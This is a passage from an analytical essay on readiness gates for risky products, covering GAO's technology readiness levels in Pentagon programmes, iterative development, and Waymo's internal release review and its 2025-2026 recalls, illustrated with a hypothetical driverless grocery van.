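A less obvious problem is that companies launched a product after they had finished developing its technology, while the Pentagon usually launched a weapon programme several years earlier, often in the middle of that development. Pentagon programmes would therefore tend to have both lower levels at launch and larger overruns, since their managers had to estimate the cost when they knew less. The submunition's sensor was at level 2 at launch but had reached level 5 by 1991, when engineering development began. GAO would still call level 5 a high risk, but the programme would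 look less extreme if 1991 were counted as its launch.

Ambitious programmes may also overrun for other reasons. A helicopter that has to be far better than its predecessors will need a harder design and more testing as well as new technology. GAO acknowledges that immature technology was only one of many causes of the Comanche's overrun, and that the Army had also changed the programme's scope, funding and pace to make it affordable. Some cost growth is normal in any case. According to the Defense Department, costs had historically grown by 30% in an 11-year development programme.

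The best evidence in the study may be a comparison within the Comanche programme. The helicopter's engine and rotor were at level 5 at launch, while its infrared sensor and integrated electronics were at level 3. The engine and rotor caused fewer problems and contributed little to the overruns. The sensor and electronics did contribute, and about ten years after launch neither had got past level 5. The comparison rules out several other explanations, because all four belonged to the same ambitious programme and went through the same changes of funding. However, electronics may simply be harder to develop than rotors, and the ratings are retrospective.

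This evidence doesn't establish exactly where a manager should set the gate. GAO recommended level 7 before the Pentagon commits to developing and producing a weapon. That matches the standard the Air Force Research Laboratory already used for starting engineering development, and it is lower than the level 8 that most of the companies required. But the study's successful group includes technologies at level 6, so the results mainly separate technologies at level 6 or above from those at level 5 or below, and don't show that level 7 is safer than level 6.

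A proper statistical test would take many programmes, use readiness levels recorded at the gate, and compare later overruns among programmes of similar size and ambition. The 1999 study doesn't attempt this. When GAO argued in its 2020 guide that readiness levels are reliable indicators of success, it reproduced the figures for the same four products.

The guide also describes the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 weapons joined by an information network. The programme had spent $12 billion and was halfway through its development schedule when GAO found that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It was cancelled in 2011, though GAO also blames its cost, the Army's acquisition strategy and weak oversight.

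The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft fits the strict view less well. None of its four critical technologies was mature when it entered development, but the programme had found a mature backup for each, and officials believed the aircraft could meet its minimum requirements with the backups. The programme later replaced all four original technologies after an assessment found them immature. Starting early still had drawbacks, as the contract grew by $1.2 billion and the contractors expected a delay of 7 to 14 months. But the Navy had a fallback, which the Army lacked for its submunition. A gate based only on the maturity of the preferred technology would treat the two programmes alike.

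### The same problem in 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) examines the same question in a larger group of programmes. Since 2018 the Pentagon has sent many of its expensive projects down a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which should produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered this route with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. GAO counts level 6 or below as immature, except for satellites. In seven of eight programmes still on the route, the technologies remained immature and needed more work before the armed forces could use them.

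Some of the delays are long. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on the fast route, has since moved to the ordinary one, and now expects to provide its first usable capability 14 years after it started. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

The F-15EX took a branch of the route meant for fielding weapons, while many of the others were there to build prototypes, which weakens the contrast between them. Even on that branch, only one of the four programmes GAO counted had fully moved into production. The figure of 18 in 40 is good evidence that early starts are common. Measuring how much delay they cause would require comparing the delays of those 18 programmes with those of the other 22, and allowing for how difficult each weapon was.

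GAO blames unclear rules for many of these starts. The department's policy says that the fast route isn't for programmes that are mainly about developing technology, but it also allows programmes to use the route to mature their capabilities. GAO recommended that the policy require programmes to start with mature technologies, or else to develop the immature ones separately. (The same report also urges programmes to deliver a basic product early and improve it in small steps.)

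The Defense Department agreed with the recommendation, but it had also agreed in 1999 that weapon managers should make sure a technology reached level 7 before taking it on. It said then that managers could already reject immature technologies, and GAO replied that in practice they often couldn't. Twenty-seven years later, almost half of the programmes on the fast route had started below level 7. The department's agreement in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its programmes will change.

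### How a readiness assessment works

A gate based on maturity needs a way to measure it. GAO calls its method a technology readiness assessment and divides it into five steps:

1. The programme manager drafts a plan that covers the purpose, the schedule, the definitions and how to handle disagreement. A team of experts, usually three to five, then reviews the plan. If the assessment is for a gate, the experts should come from outside the programme.
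2. The manager proposes a list of critical technologies. The team confirms or changes it, and records why it left other technologies off.
3. The team agrees with the manager on what evidence will be enough, checks the tests and their conditions, and gives each technology a level. It can also ask for more data, or decline to give a level if the tests were inadequate.
4. The team writes a report. Managers check the facts and respond in writing, and they have to support any disagreement with evidence.
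5. Officials use the report to decide whether the programme may advance. If a technology is immature, the manager can find a backup or write a plan, with costs and dates, for maturing it.

Outsiders join the team at the first step, but their independence affects the result most at the second and third, where they can add a technology that the manager left out or refuse to accept a test. To do this well, they have to look at more than the final report. GAO wants them to interview the people who ran the tests and verify that the test article and environment were suitable.

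The assessment team is not fully independent, because the manager writes the first plan, proposes the first list and often recruits the team. GAO mentions anecdotal reports that managers and developers have influenced ratings because of budgets or schedules. Where independent experts are scarce, it suggests that a separate review board check the team's work. It also encourages programmes to run lighter assessments of their own between gates, but wants the full procedure before a major commitment of money.

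The second step deserves the most attention, because the team won't rate a technology that isn't on the list. Teams usually break the product into parts and ask two sets of questions about each. The technical questions are about whether the part is new, modified, or going into a new environment, and the programme questions are about whether it could seriously affect cost, schedule or performance. A part that gets at least one "yes" in each set is a candidate for the list.

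For the van's brakes, which come from an established supplier and are used as the supplier intended, the answer to every technical question would be "no." A camera used for years to count boxes in a warehouse would get a "yes" if the van uses it to find pedestrians at night. It would also get a "yes" in the second set of questions, since the van can't meet its requirements without it. An engineer who knows the camera well may still regard it as proven. GAO reports that this happened with the Crusader, an Army artillery system. The Army failed to list all of the technologies, partly because the department had long experience with some of them.

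### A short list at the Navy

A readiness assessment can understate risk if its list of critical technologies is incomplete, as happened with the Navy's Columbia-class submarines. The Navy plans to build 12 of these submarines to carry nuclear missiles, at a cost of $126 billion. It assessed their readiness in 2015, and in December 2017 GAO compared that assessment with its own criteria. Oakley (2018) explains in *Using GAO's Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* that the Navy defined critical technologies more restrictively than GAO did. The Navy therefore left several technologies off the list and understated the programme's technical risk. According to GAO, Congress may not have had full information about the risks while it was committing more and more money.

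Such an assessment can mislead even if every level in it is correct. If a programme has nine critical technologies but lists only the five at level 7, its report will truthfully state that all the listed technologies are mature. A reader can't detect the omission from the levels alone, so the recorded reasons for leaving technologies off the list are very important.

A short list can be drawn up in good faith, since GAO itself warns that listing too many technologies can take money and attention away from the ones that most need them. But the department that wants the submarine has an interest in a list that makes the submarine look ready, so it shouldn't make the final decision on the definition. By 2026 the first submarine was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, according to the programme's own estimate. The delay doesn't prove GAO right about the missing technologies,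 because ships run late for many reasons.

Some programmes have listed no critical technologies at all. GAO found 11 that had entered the Pentagon's fast route since 2018 without identifying any or planning to do so later in that effort. One was the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle. The Army identified its critical technologies seven years after placing it on the route, and then judged several immature. Until then, reviewers applying a rule that all critical technologies must be mature would have had none to assess.

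### What the scale handles badly

Even with a complete list, the levels don't cover how well the parts work together. This was a problem on the Comanche, whose electronics contractor struggled to get several modules to run at the same time within size and weight limits. Engineers have proposed separate scales for the readiness of connections between parts and of whole systems, but GAO says such scales have had varying success.

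Whole designs can be immature too. Each of a ship's technologies can have a high maturity level before anyone has settled where the pipes and cables go. In November 2025 the Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two, after what GAO describes as years of design instability.

The levels also put stages in order without measuring the distance between them. Moving from level 6 to level 7 may take far more work than moving from level 3 to level 4, so a manager can't tell from a level how much more time or money a technology will need. Averaging the levels is even more misleading. If nine of the van's technologies are at level 8 and one is at level 3, the average is 7.5, which is above GAO's threshold even though the van depends on a technology at an early stage of development. GAO avoids this by giving a group of technologies the level of its least mature member. It also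 points to supplementary methods for estimating the work, cost, time and chance of failure involved in reaching the next level.

GAO concedes that terms such as "relevant environment" and "operational environment" mean different things in different organisations and disciplines. Two honest teams could therefore test the same radar in the same way and give it different levels. Agreeing on the evidence before the assessment helps, but it doesn't make one programme's level 6 comparable with another's.

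The scale is harder to apply to software than to hardware. Assessors can judge software that controls a physical device partly by watching the device, but standalone software has no physical properties to observe, and its developers may change it every few weeks. Old code can also become a new technology when somebody puts it to a different use, and teams don't always notice. GAO suggests including a software engineer on the assessment team and said in its guide that methods for assessing software-only systems were still evolving.

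Some software failures have little to do with whether the technology works. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a new control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme wasn't incorporating user feedback, which left a growing list of unaddressed problems. A higher readiness level at the start wouldn't necessarily have prevented that.

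Systems that learn from data raise a further difficulty, because GAO lists separate evidence for hardware and software at each level but none specific to software whose behaviour comes from training. Hardware moves up the scale as it becomes more like the final product and as engineers test it in more realistic places. A trained pedestrian detector can run in its final form on a desktop computer from the first day, so its likeness to the final product is a poor measure of its maturity. Its maturity depends on the range of streets, weather and people on which engineers have tested it.

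Level 7 requires a test in the operational environment, and GAO wants enough repetitions for the result to be statistically significant. The assessors still have to decide which conditions those repetitions should cover. A detector could pass thousands of trials during a dry week in the suburb without being tested on a wheelchair in the rain. Experts consulted for the guide also think a rating stays valid for about one to six months, depending on the technology, which is too long for a detector that developers retrain every two weeks. A team could address both problems by attaching to each rating the kind of test record that verified status requires, because reviewers would learn more from the record than from the level.

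## The view that small steps in real use work better than fixed gates

GAO has argued for maturity gates for decades, but it harshly criticises how the Pentagon runs them. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes programmes that pass their early reviews on "paperwork and promises" and then "fail slow", absorbing money for years before anyone stops them. Major programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver even a first usable capability. GAO recommends an approach used by commercial companies that resembles agile software development. Programmes would build a small working version early, test it with the people who will use it, and improve it in short cycles.

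### What large gates get wrong

GAO contrasts two ways of running a project:

| | Linear development | Iterative development |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Fixed in full at the start | Change as the team demonstrates what works |
| Aim of the work | Complying with the original requirements | Serving users and the mission |
| Measure of performance | Cost, schedule and performance targets set early | Repeated judgements of whether the results justify more money |

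A large gate pushes a project towards the linear column, because reviewers need something definite to approve. Suppose the grocery van's team promises at its first gate that the van will carry 40 crates. Two years later, after the team has ordered the chassis, trial deliveries show that most customers order one or two crates, and that a van that size blocks half the suburb's streets when it stops. The team could have learned this in its first month with a borrowed van and a human driver.

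Teams can also pass gates by producing documents rather than working systems. In *The Lean Machine*, Oosterwal (2010) recalls his time at a car company he calls Roaring Motors, which had rebuilt its development process around six phases and 863 tasks, spread over four years. At the end of each phase, executives compared the team's presentation with a checklist, and the project could proceed if the tasks were complete. In one year the engineering department overspent its budget by 15%, delivered 26% of its projects late and cancelled 23% of those it had started. Then a customer wanted a new product in 30 weeks, and Oosterwal couldn't see how to complete 863 tasks in that time. This is one manager's memoir, and some of the late projects may have begun under the older process, but the reviews he describes could be thorough without anyone looking at a working product.

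Faults that appear only when the parts come together are probably the most expensive problem. *Build incrementally with fast, integrated learning cycles*, from the Scaled Agile Framework, a set of methods for agile development in large organisations, uses Oosterwal's term "false positive feasibility" for the belief that a project is on course when its problems are hidden. For example, if nobody connected the van's detector to its planning software until month 19, the mismatch between them could go unnoticed through 18 months of truthful progress reports. Customers and developers often respond to such surprises by defining requirements even more heavily at the start and adding stricter gates, which Scaled Agile thinks makes the problem worse.

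### Oosterwal's claim about punctual gates

Scaled Agile Framework's *Base milestones on objective evaluation of working systems* opens with a quotation from Oosterwal's book. He found "no correlation between exiting phase gates on time and project success", and his data suggested that "the inverse might be true".

The data appear to be internal records from Harley-Davidson, where Oosterwal was later an executive. His chapter *Integration Points and False Positive Feasibility* begins with Tony Wilcox, who was in charge of knowledge management in his office, studying how long projects took to get through building and testing. Scaled Agile repeats the conclusion without giving the number of projects, the definition of success or the size of the correlation. Outsiders would struggle to check the finding even with those details, because Oosterwal altered unpublished company figures to keep them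 confidential. This makes it weak support for a principle about objective evidence.

Even if the claim is correct, it is only about whether projects pass gates on time. Reviewers might let one project through on schedule because its checklist is complete, and hold another for two months until its brakes work. If the first project then failed and the second succeeded, the company's records would link late exits with success, even though the gate had helped the second project. Oosterwal's finding is a good reason to distrust "passed on time" as a sign of progress, but a weak reason to abolish gates that require real tests.

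Oosterwal kept checkpoints. In *Learning Cycles*, another chapter of the book, the lean development writer Allen Ward pounds a table and shouts "Phase gate is evil!", and Oosterwal reports that his own views changed as he learned more. But he also holds that a project is in trouble when its integration points slip, meaning the dates on which a team joins the parts and tests the result. So he still cares about deadlines, provided that something has to run on the day. The book's publisher credits his methods with a fourfold increase in Harley-Davidson's product development throughput in half the time, but without a comparison company it's hard to know how much the methods contributed.

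### How a small step works

The van's team would begin with a minimum viable product, the smallest service that customers would find useful. It might serve 12 streets on dry mornings with a safety driver aboard. The team can limit the service by leaving out night deliveries and most of the suburb, but it can't relax the safety requirements, such as having an emergency stop.

The team then picks a short cycle, say three weeks, and writes down what it wants to learn and what result it expects. In the first week it changes the software that chooses where to stop. In the second it installs the change in the complete van and repeats every track test the change could have affected. In the third it makes 100 deliveries. The team tests the complete van because, according to Scaled Agile, only integration of the whole system truly measures progress.

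Somebody now has to decide whether to continue, change course or stop. If the team predicted 95 legal stops and got 88, it might spend another cycle on the problem or drop the two worst streets. It also has to be willing to remove a technology that lags. If the new rain radar still has the fault that would have kept 80 people waiting for six months, the van can go out without the radar and stay in the depot when it rains, while the eight radar engineers keep working separately.

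Each of these decisions is still a gate, only with much less at stake. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, argues for redesigning gates to maximise the speed of learning, because AI now lets firms prototype and test in days instead of months. This makes sense for questions that a prototype can answer, but writing software faster doesn't reduce the testing needed to rule out rare failures. The van still needs about 30,000 failure-free miles to rule out a rate of one failure per 10,000 miles.

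### What leading companies do, and how few weapon programmes follow them

GAO bases its advice on what it found at leading product development companies. These companies review each product's business case at least every six months, including user needs, the product's definition, its value to the company and its schedule. They hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for the minimum product. They work in three overlapping cycles: modelling and simulation, validation with physical and digital prototypes, and production. They stop changing a version's hardware before production, knowing they can add functions later through software.

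GAO picked 14 such companies for a 2023 study partly for their records of innovation and financial success. The sample therefore can't show how many unsuccessful companies worked the same way, a weakness it shares with the sample in GAO's 1999 study of technology maturity.

Few defence programmes have tried it. Of 48 that GAO reviewed in 2026, 16 reported having, developing or planning a minimum viable product that meets all of GAO's criteria. Many of those are only plans. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that one of 19 major programmes and four of 23 on the Pentagon's fast route have implemented one. Even on the fast route, 14 of the 23 don't intend to develop one. By contrast, 45 of the 48 programmes collect user feedback or plan to. But only 13 have or plan formal agreements that keep users involved during development, and without one a busy programme can easily ignore the feedback.

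Producing several versions isn't enough either. Since 2018 the Army has had three acquisition efforts for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. It produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which fell short of soldiers' needs. Those units will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing. The Army could presumably have learned the same things from far fewer units.

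### How small steps limit harm

For a driverless vehicle, the best argument for small steps concerns injuries more than money. Suppose the van has a fault that every test has missed, and that causes one injury per 100,000 miles. The expected number of injuries is the distance driven multiplied by that rate. If each van drives 100 miles a day, the size of the first fleet matters enormously:

| Vans | Miles in 20 days | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury | Expected injuries in 10 more days |
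|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 2 | 86% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 20 | Almost 100% | 10 |

The last column matters if the fleet keeps driving during the ten days engineers spend tracing the fault. In that time, a thousand vans would cause ten more injuries, and ten vans would probably cause none.

However, starting small prevents injuries only if the team finds the fault before the fleet grows. If the team learns nothing from its ten vans and expands anyway, it will eventually drive the same 2 million miles and can expect the same 20 injuries. It may well learn nothing, since the small fleet has an 82% chance of completing its 20 days without hurting anyone. The small step is meant to find faults, so a clean record alone doesn't justify expanding.

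Near misses give a small step a better chance of revealing the fault. If the fault causes 50 near misses for every injury, the ten vans should have about ten near misses in 20,000 miles, and the chance of having none is below one in 20,000. The vans must record these events, and somebody must examine them before approving more vans, so a small step needs exit criteria too. Waymo's gradual rollout relies on similar reasoning.

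### Errors that nobody can take back

Small steps work when errors are visible, limited and reversible. These conditions can fail even for the van. If the team sends new software to all 1,000 vans overnight, any fault in it reaches the whole fleet at once, however minor the change looked. The team can withdraw a van or restore its old software, but it can't undo an injury. Starting with ten vans reduces the number of people a hidden fault is likely to hurt, but those people never agreed to take part in a test. So the team still needs strong evidence before it removes the safety driver from the first van.

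Other decisions can't start small. Engineers can and should fly a spacecraft many times without a crew, but the first crewed flight exposes everyone aboard to the full risk, so the evidence has to be sufficient before launch.

Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, is similar. While a developer runs the model on its own computers, it can give access to a few hundred customers, watch for misuse and withdraw access if necessary. Once it publishes the weights, other people can copy them, so the developer can't recall the model if somebody discovers a month later that it gives dangerous help with weapons. Limited access beforehand can supply evidence for the decision to publish, but it can't replace the gate.

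An advocate of small steps could fairly answer that most decisions aren't like this, and that delay also does harm. GAO points out that every month of delay leaves soldiers relying on older, less capable equipment. This is a good argument against applying the standards of a crewed launch to a change in the van's delivery screen. It is weaker when a project builds expensive hardware, which is hard to experiment with once it is partly built. The Navy took up contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six of its Constellation frigates before completing their basic and functional design, and later ended work on four of them.

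### Mature technology first, iteration afterwards

In a 2026 presentation, GAO summarises the theme of its traditional criteria as "knowledge attainment" and that of the new ones as "speed to market". It still applies the maturity gate to each technology, but applies the short cycles to the product. GAO found that leading companies include only technologies that will be mature by the time product development begins, for example at level 7, and save the others for later versions. Its 2026 recommendation for the fast route follows the same reasoning.

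For the van, the camera and brakes would go into the first version. The radar would stay in its own project until it worked on real streets in the rain, and might join the third version. The short cycles would expose problems that readiness levels tend to miss, such as parts that don't work together and features that nobody wants.

The combination needs flexible requirements, because the team can't leave the radar out if the contract requires deliveries in heavy rain from the first day. The radar project also needs its own money and staff. GAO found that programmes on the fast route have no other way to mature their technologies, which probably helps explain why so many include immature ones, as weapon programmes already did in 1999.

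Flexible requirements also make a project harder to judge. A team that can revise its targets every six months can loosen or drop the ones it missed. The team can guard against this by fixing the safety limits for the whole project and writing down each cycle's pass mark before the test, while leaving the features open to change. Somebody still has to decide whether a dropped requirement was unnecessary or merely inconvenient, and the people who know the product well enough to tell are often the ones who built it.

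## The view that developers can judge their own readiness through structured review

Developers know their products closely, which may be a good reason to let them judge when a product is ready, provided they follow a fixed procedure. Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how a driverless car company might do this. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo proposed in 2021 that US regulation should begin with self-certification, in which each manufacturer would write a detailed safety case and certify it itself. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by nine Waymo employees, describes how the company approves a release. It proposes twelve criteria for the decision and explains who applies them.

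The developer has most of the data. Waymo's reviewers use tests of the new software and road records from earlier releases, which outsiders can see only if Waymo shares them. A developer's staff also know where the data are weak. Suppose the grocery van's detector misses 2% of pedestrians in a trial. The engineer who ran the trial may know that nearly all the misses came from one camera with a loose mount, which needs a very different repair from a software fault. Favarò and colleagues consider the experts who own each test method "ideally suited" to recommend its targets because of their detailed knowledge of the method.

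The software also changes quickly. In June 2026 Waymo began installing a repair eight days after deciding on a recall, and its cars began returning to freeways nine days after that. These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. An outside body that took three months over each review could easily be examining software that was no longer in the cars.

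A developer's mistakes also hurt the developer. Waymo owns all the cars in that recall, so it can't leave the repair to customers, and a serious crash could shut down its service. This gives it a strong incentive to be careful, but an incomplete one, because a pedestrian hit by a car bears most of the harm. A delayed launch also costs the company money immediately, while a rare fault may not appear for a year.

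### Twelve criteria for a release

The criteria fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether the hazard analyses and the resulting safety work are complete |
| | Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| | Verification and validation | Tests of each requirement, and the risk from any without a pass |
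| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous situations that other road users create |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
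| | High severity | Behaviour in situations that could cause grave injuries |
| Faults and monitoring | Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm each bug could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
| | Field safety | New dangers that appear once the cars are in service |

Some of these criteria measure the company's work as well as the car's performance. To assess system safety, for example, reviewers ask what percentage of the planned analyses the engineers have finished. Such a criterion can show only that the search for hazards was thorough.

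Engineers predict collision risk by estimating how many crashes of each severity the release will have per million miles. They combine real collisions and near misses with counterfactual simulations, then compare the result with a human crash rate, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Suppose human drivers in the van's suburb have one injury crash per million miles, and the van's predicted rate is 0.4. If the range of uncertainty is 0.2 to 0.7, the van is very probably safer than the humans. If it is 0.1 to 1.5, the estimate is much less reassuring. Reviewers also check whether the release is better than earlier ones and how it handles particular kinds of encounter, since collisions with cyclists at right turns could have risen even if the overall rate is 0.4.

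Collision avoidance testing compares the car with a reference driver in situations where somebody else does something dangerous. Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents an unimpaired driver who watches the danger as it develops. This is a demanding standard, because real drivers sometimes look away. In each scenario, Waymo rates the car as better than, worse than or equal to the model, based on whether a collision happens and how badly it would injure people. Waymo then grades the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score.

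In 200 hypothetical scenarios where a child runs into the road, the van might match the model in 180, do better in 14 and do worse in six. It would come out ahead overall, but the group score alone wouldn't show why an attentive human would have done better in those six. The method also covers only dangers that others create. Other criteria, such as the rules of the road, have to catch faults like driving into a closed lane, where the car itself creates the danger.

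Risk management deals with requirements that are missing or inadequate. For example, the van's specification might not mention fire hoses, and in simulation the van drives over one. Engineers rate the risk by how likely the event is and how much harm it could do, then try to reduce it. If the risk is still above "very low", Waymo's process makes it an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The criterion is satisfied when somebody has reviewed and approved each escalated issue and the team is meeting its deadlines. This wording apparently allows a release with issues still open, which makes an approved issue rather like a waiver.

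### Who approves a release

Three levels of staff take part in the decision. The owner of each test method recommends its targets, writes a report on how the release performed and presents it at the review. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders examines the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for the whole process. Separate reviews cover operations and incident handling.

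The same levels set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation cycle. The owners propose them, the committee turns them into guidance, and the board approves them, sometimes with changes. Setting targets in advance gives some protection against choosing a standard to fit the results. But the owner who proposes a method's pass mark also reports whether the release met it, so the protection depends on how hard the committee and the board question both the pass mark and the reported result.

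The safety case adds another check, written by a team led by certified safety experts. Favarò and colleagues explained in 2023 that these experts had neither developed nor practised the methods they were assessing. The team must argue that each method's criterion is reasonable and its evidence credible. It also records the method's limitations and the rejected alternatives, with reasons. The method owners check that the team has described their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

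This safety case mainly covers Waymo's process, and is meant to show that Waymo will get safe releases if it applies its methods properly. That is useful because a flaw in a method could affect every release that depends on it. However, a sound method can still be applied badly to one release, or miss a fault it wasn't designed to find. The 2023 paper also concedes that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system.

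### Approval with limits attached

The Safety Board also decides how the company may use a release. It can leave difficult conditions, such as denser fog, out of the operating domain. It can cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles between cities, and introduce the software gradually under extra monitoring.

How the board divides miles between cities can greatly affect the expected harm. Suppose a release would cause 0.2 injury crashes per million miles in a dry city and 1.0 in a rainy one. If the fleet drives a million miles, split equally between the two, the expected number of injury crashes is 0.6. If the board instead assigns 90% of the miles to the dry city, the expected number falls by more than half, to 0.28, with the same software and total distance.

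These options let the board use a release where the evidence is strong while engineers work on its weaknesses. They may also make refusal less likely, because the board can always approve a smaller deployment instead. Favarò and colleagues do report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment, and that a single event has led Waymo to restrict a service already running, but they don't say how often either happened.

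### When one result is bad

Waymo has no formal rule that one criterion outranks another. Its reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement, so a release doesn't automatically fail because one of them is poor. Here is an invented scorecard for a new release of the van's software, with five criteria for brevity:

| Criterion | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | At most 0.8 injury crashes per million miles | 0.4 | Yes |
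| Collision avoidance | At least level with the reference driver in every group | Ahead in every group | Yes |
| Impeded progress | At most 5 blocked roads per 10,000 miles | 3 | Yes |
| Risk management | No overdue issues | None overdue | Yes |
| Rules of the road | Enters at most 1 of 200 closed lanes in simulation | Enters 6 | No |

The release fails if every criterion must be met, but a board using overall judgement could approve it. The current software might have a predicted rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, so if the fleet drives a million miles a month, each month's delay would add 0.3 expected injury crashes. The board might also program the vans to avoid streets with planned roadworks, which would reduce the danger from closed lanes.

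Waymo prefers overall judgement because it doesn't think any one method can cover all the risks with enough confidence. Favarò and colleagues add that an unreasonable level of risk seldom shows up as a single failing indicator, and that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one total. The criteria also mature at different speeds. Waymo often introduces a new one for information only, before making it a formal part of the decision. Requiring every criterion to be met would let a crude new measurement block a release that is safer than the current one.

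Another argument for judgement is that a good release can miss a target by chance. If it has a 5% chance of narrowly missing each of twelve targets, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A rule that requires every target to be met would then reject nearly half of good releases. The team could reduce this by running more tests or by setting targets that a good release will clear comfortably, but both have drawbacks.

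Reviewers who rely on overall judgement can explain away almost any bad result once they have seen it. The van's board agreed to a limit of one closed lane in 200. If it accepts six in 200, it should have to explain what it has learned since setting the limit. A strict rule with waivers would allow the same release but put the exception on record. The project could also keep a strict rule for the few failures that could kill somebody before anyone can react, and use judgement for the rest. I expect most safety engineers would want the strict rule for closed lanes, where people may be working on foot.

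Outsiders can't tell how demanding Waymo's limits are, because the 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets. The paper says industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measurements to use. It refers readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. Without the figures for a release, though, readers can't tell whether it passed easily, passed narrowly or missed a target that the board then excused. Everyone who could tell, from the method owners to the safety case's final reviewer, works at Waymo.

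### Waymo's record by late 2026

The best evidence for Waymo's process is its crash record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 161 million miles are enough to demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Deaths are much rarer, and even without a single one, 270 million miles would only roughly match the distance needed to show that the cars' death rate was no higher than the American average in 2013.

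Waymo made this comparison itself, and its fairness depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions its cars drive in. If the comparison is roughly right, Waymo's reviewers have not been approving cars that injure people more often than human drivers do. The comparison can't show how much the review contributed to that result, since good engineers might have produced safe software under a weaker process. *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of its approach, presents crash data as a check on the predictions the company makes before release. The check is sensible, but outsiders would need the predictions for each release to repeat it.

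An average can also hide a specific danger, as Favarò and colleagues themselves noted in 2023 when they argued for judging individual events alongside overall rates. The company's recalls provide several examples.

Waymo's 2026 flood recall shows how quickly an internal review can act. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected possible floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed and kept going, although the water was too deep to cross. The same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of such floods, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An outside body would find it hard to respond faster. But the review before release had allowed cars onto fast roads without ensuring they would stop for deep water.

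The school bus recall raises more doubt about the review itself. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* dates the affected software to a release on 20 August, which suggests that an update Waymo had approved introduced the fault. Waymo finished installing a repair in November, but most of the incidents now under investigation happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up students, as recorded in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator.

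St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March. That may mean a later change worked, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. In November the regulator began examining whether the original repair was adequate and has not yet reached a conclusion.

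### The return to the freeways

The freeway incidents are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with confidence in self-judgement, because the problem recurred after Waymo had identified and repaired it. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information, and a week later it decided on a recall. According to NHTSA, the repaired software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one.

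Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. It requires a readiness decision for each software upgrade, so its reviewers presumably judged the repair sufficient. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

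California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. One car's attempt to get past a police traffic break also contributed to the decision. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

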